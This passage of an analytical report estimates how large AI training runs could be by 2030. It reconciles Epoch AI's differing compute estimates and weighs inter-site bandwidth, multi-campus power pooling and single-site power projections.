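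The errors in capacity and share partly cancel. With 50 GW of capacity in the country, a training run needs only 10% of it to match a 5 GW campus. The corrected pool calculated earlier, about 5.5 GW, would have only 10% more power than that campus.

Longer runs raise the single-campus and multi-campus ceilings by the same factor, so the relative gain from using several campuses stays the same. But duration does affect whether a run of a given size needs more than one campus. One 5 GW campus could complete the 2e29 FLOP run in 270 days, but finishing it in 60 days would require about 20 GW, more than anyone expects a single campus to have by 2030.

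Training runs can't keep getting longer at their past rate for much longer. Epoch extrapolates that frontier training compute will grow 4.8-fold a year, and that by about March 2029 (90% interval: February 2028 to November 2030) a run would have to last a full year to stay on trend. If developers won't train for longer than that, they will have to add power faster to keep up, which makes pooling power across campuses more valuable.

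### If the links are slower than Epoch assumed

The bandwidth rows in the table use Epoch's 2024 batch size of 60 million tokens and assume that all communication overlaps with computation. Under those conditions, 400 Tbps, the figure Microsoft has given for its network, supports 1.2e29 FLOP in 150 days. A single 5 GW campus could perform as much computation in that time without long-distance links.

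The result depends heavily on the batch size and on how much communication can happen during computation. The last column below uses batches of 700 million tokens, about the critical size for a 2e29 FLOP run, but allows only 5% of the run for communication. The figures in both columns leave out travel time and are for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

| Bandwidth between sites | 60 million tokens per batch, full overlap | 700 million tokens per batch, 5% of time |
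|---|---|---|
| 400 Tbps | 1.2e29 FLOP | 6.8e28 FLOP |
| 1 Pbps | 2.9e29 FLOP | 1.7e29 FLOP |
| 6 Pbps | 1.7e30 FLOP | 1.0e30 FLOP |
| 20 Pbps | 5.8e30 FLOP | 3.4e30 FLOP |

At 6 Pbps, the links could support a run several times larger than 2e29 FLOP in either column. A 1 Pbps link is close to the limit for a 2e29 FLOP run, and 400 Tbps isn't enough in either column. If developers could use both the larger batches and full overlap, even 400 Tbps would support 1.4e30 FLOP, so Microsoft's network might be adequate with good enough software. Sparse models would need more bandwidth for the same compute.

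Methods such as DiLoCo, in which sites exchange changes to the model only occasionally, would remove the bandwidth limit but make the model somewhat worse. The ceiling in FLOP wouldn't fall, but the model would be only as good as one trained with less power at a single site. Based on the losses estimated from small models, an 8 GW pool would be equivalent to a single site of about 7.5 GW if split into four groups, 5.3 GW if split into eight, and 4.4 GW if split into 23. One 5 GW campus would therefore produce a better model than the pool split into 23 groups.

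Restricting training to campuses in one region is another way to weaken the assumption. Google appears to have already trained across at least that wide an area. EPRI reports that Jeff Dean, a Gemini leader, described the training of Gemini 1.5 as spread over several metropolitan areas, though the distances are unknown. But the power gain may be small. Epoch projected about 10 GW by 2030 for all the data centers in Northern Virginia. Even if all of that went to AI, a run using 26% of it would have only 2.6 GW, about as much as Fairwater in Wisconsin. A region with several new campuses from the same developer could supply more, but reaching the high multi-site estimate requires long-haul links.

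### Why 10 GW gives less than 6 GW

Epoch's two analyses seem to disagree. In 2024, Epoch calculated that a 6 GW training run could reach 2e29 FLOP. In 2025, it estimated only 5e28 FLOP for a 10 GW run. The 2025 estimate is nearly seven times lower per gigawatt.

Three assumptions explain the difference. The table starts with the 2025 run and changes them one by one until it matches the 2024 run.

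| Step | Size of run |
|---|---|
| 10 GW of GB200 chips, 30% utilization, 100 days | 4.8e28 FLOP, which Epoch rounds to 5e28 |
| Reduce power to 6 GW | 2.9e28 FLOP |
| Replace the GB200s with the chips Epoch expected by 2030 | 7.3e28 FLOP |
| Raise utilization to 40% | 9.8e28 FLOP |
| Extend the run to 216 days | 2.1e29 FLOP |

The newer chips make the largest difference, a factor of almost 2.6. The longer run accounts for a factor of 2.2, and the higher utilization for an increase of a third. The run length of 216 days comes from Epoch's expectation that the 2030 run would last three times as long as the 72-day run for Llama 3.1 405B.

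The 2025 figure assumes GB200 chips, so it is not a lower estimate of what 10 GW could do in 2030. Epoch AI noted that a real 10 GW cluster would probably have better hardware. With the more efficient chips, the same 100-day run would reach about 1.2e29 FLOP.

The expected improvement in chips also looks achievable. Chips would have to improve by about 21% a year to become almost 2.6 times as efficient as the GB200 between 2025 and 2030, and EPRI found past rates of 26 to 40%. Both utilization assumptions are ordinary, since EPRI gives 30 to 40% as typical. The assumed duration of 216 days is more debatable, because it is slightly longer than EPRI considered plausible and more than three times the two months that recent reports suggest.

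A third pair of figures seems to fit neither analysis. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest run would use about 1e29 FLOP and 10 GW by 2030. With the expected chips and 40% utilization, a 10 GW run reaches 1e29 FLOP in about 62 days, close to the two months at which the length of frontier runs may have settled. Epoch extrapolated the two numbers separately, so the match suggests only that they are compatible.

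None of the three assumptions changes the ratio between the compute ceiling for one campus and the ceiling for several, as long as both use the same chips for the same time. Lower utilization or a shorter run reduces both ceilings by the same proportion.

### What single-site projections imply

Other forecasts put much more power at one site. The research organization RAND said training could need up to 1 GW in one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. An April 2025 paper by Epoch projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

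The table converts each projection into a 150-day run with the chips Epoch expected by 2030.

| Projection for 2030 | Power | Where the power would be | Run in 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 1 to 5 GW | One campus | 2.4e28 to 1.2e29 FLOP |
| RAND, quoted by TweakTown | 8 GW | One location | 2.0e29 FLOP |
| Epoch AI's supercomputer paper | 9 GW | One supercomputer | 2.2e29 FLOP |
| *AI in 2030* | 10 GW | One or several sites | 2.4e29 FLOP |
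| EPRI | 4 to 16 GW | One or several sites | 9.8e28 to 3.9e29 FLOP |

Only the first row estimates how much power a campus could get. The others extrapolate how much developers would want if past growth continued, so they are poor evidence that anyone could supply 8 or 9 GW to one site. Epoch's supercomputer paper said the chips and money would probably be available, but noted that 9 GW was more than any existing industrial facility uses, so companies might turn to decentralized training. If they couldn't split training across sites, and the largest campus had 5 GW, the run would be a little over half the size a 9 GW system would allow.

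*AI in 2030* comes closest to describing a lower ceiling. Epoch AI wrote there that runs beyond "low gigawatt" scale might be logistically impossible by 2030, though it thought spreading them over several data centers would lessen the problem. If low gigawatts means 2 or 3 GW, a 150-day run would reach 5e28 to 7e28 FLOP, a quarter to just over a third of the headline figure. In its summary of the work with EPRI, Epoch AI also said multi-site training may let runs exceed the power limits of single sites, but it did not estimate by how much.

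Nothing published in 2026 seems to have replaced the 2024 estimate. Between April and November, Epoch AI added entries to its list of scaling research on topics such as chip sales, spending and inference capacity, but none presents a new ceiling for 2030 or a different view of multi-site training.

The seven-month doubling of computing capacity at the largest site, reported in the June entry, gives some support to a higher one-campus ceiling. A 150-day run of 2e29 FLOP needs the equivalent of about 19 million H100s, 25 times the 769,000 at Fairwater in Atlanta. A site that matched Fairwater in mid-2026 and doubled every seven months could reach 19 million in early 2029. But the power planned for new sites is growing more slowly. At that slower rate, with chips becoming 26 to 40% more efficient each year, one campus would reach 19 million between mid-2030 and early 2031, probably too late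 to finish the run by the end of 2030.
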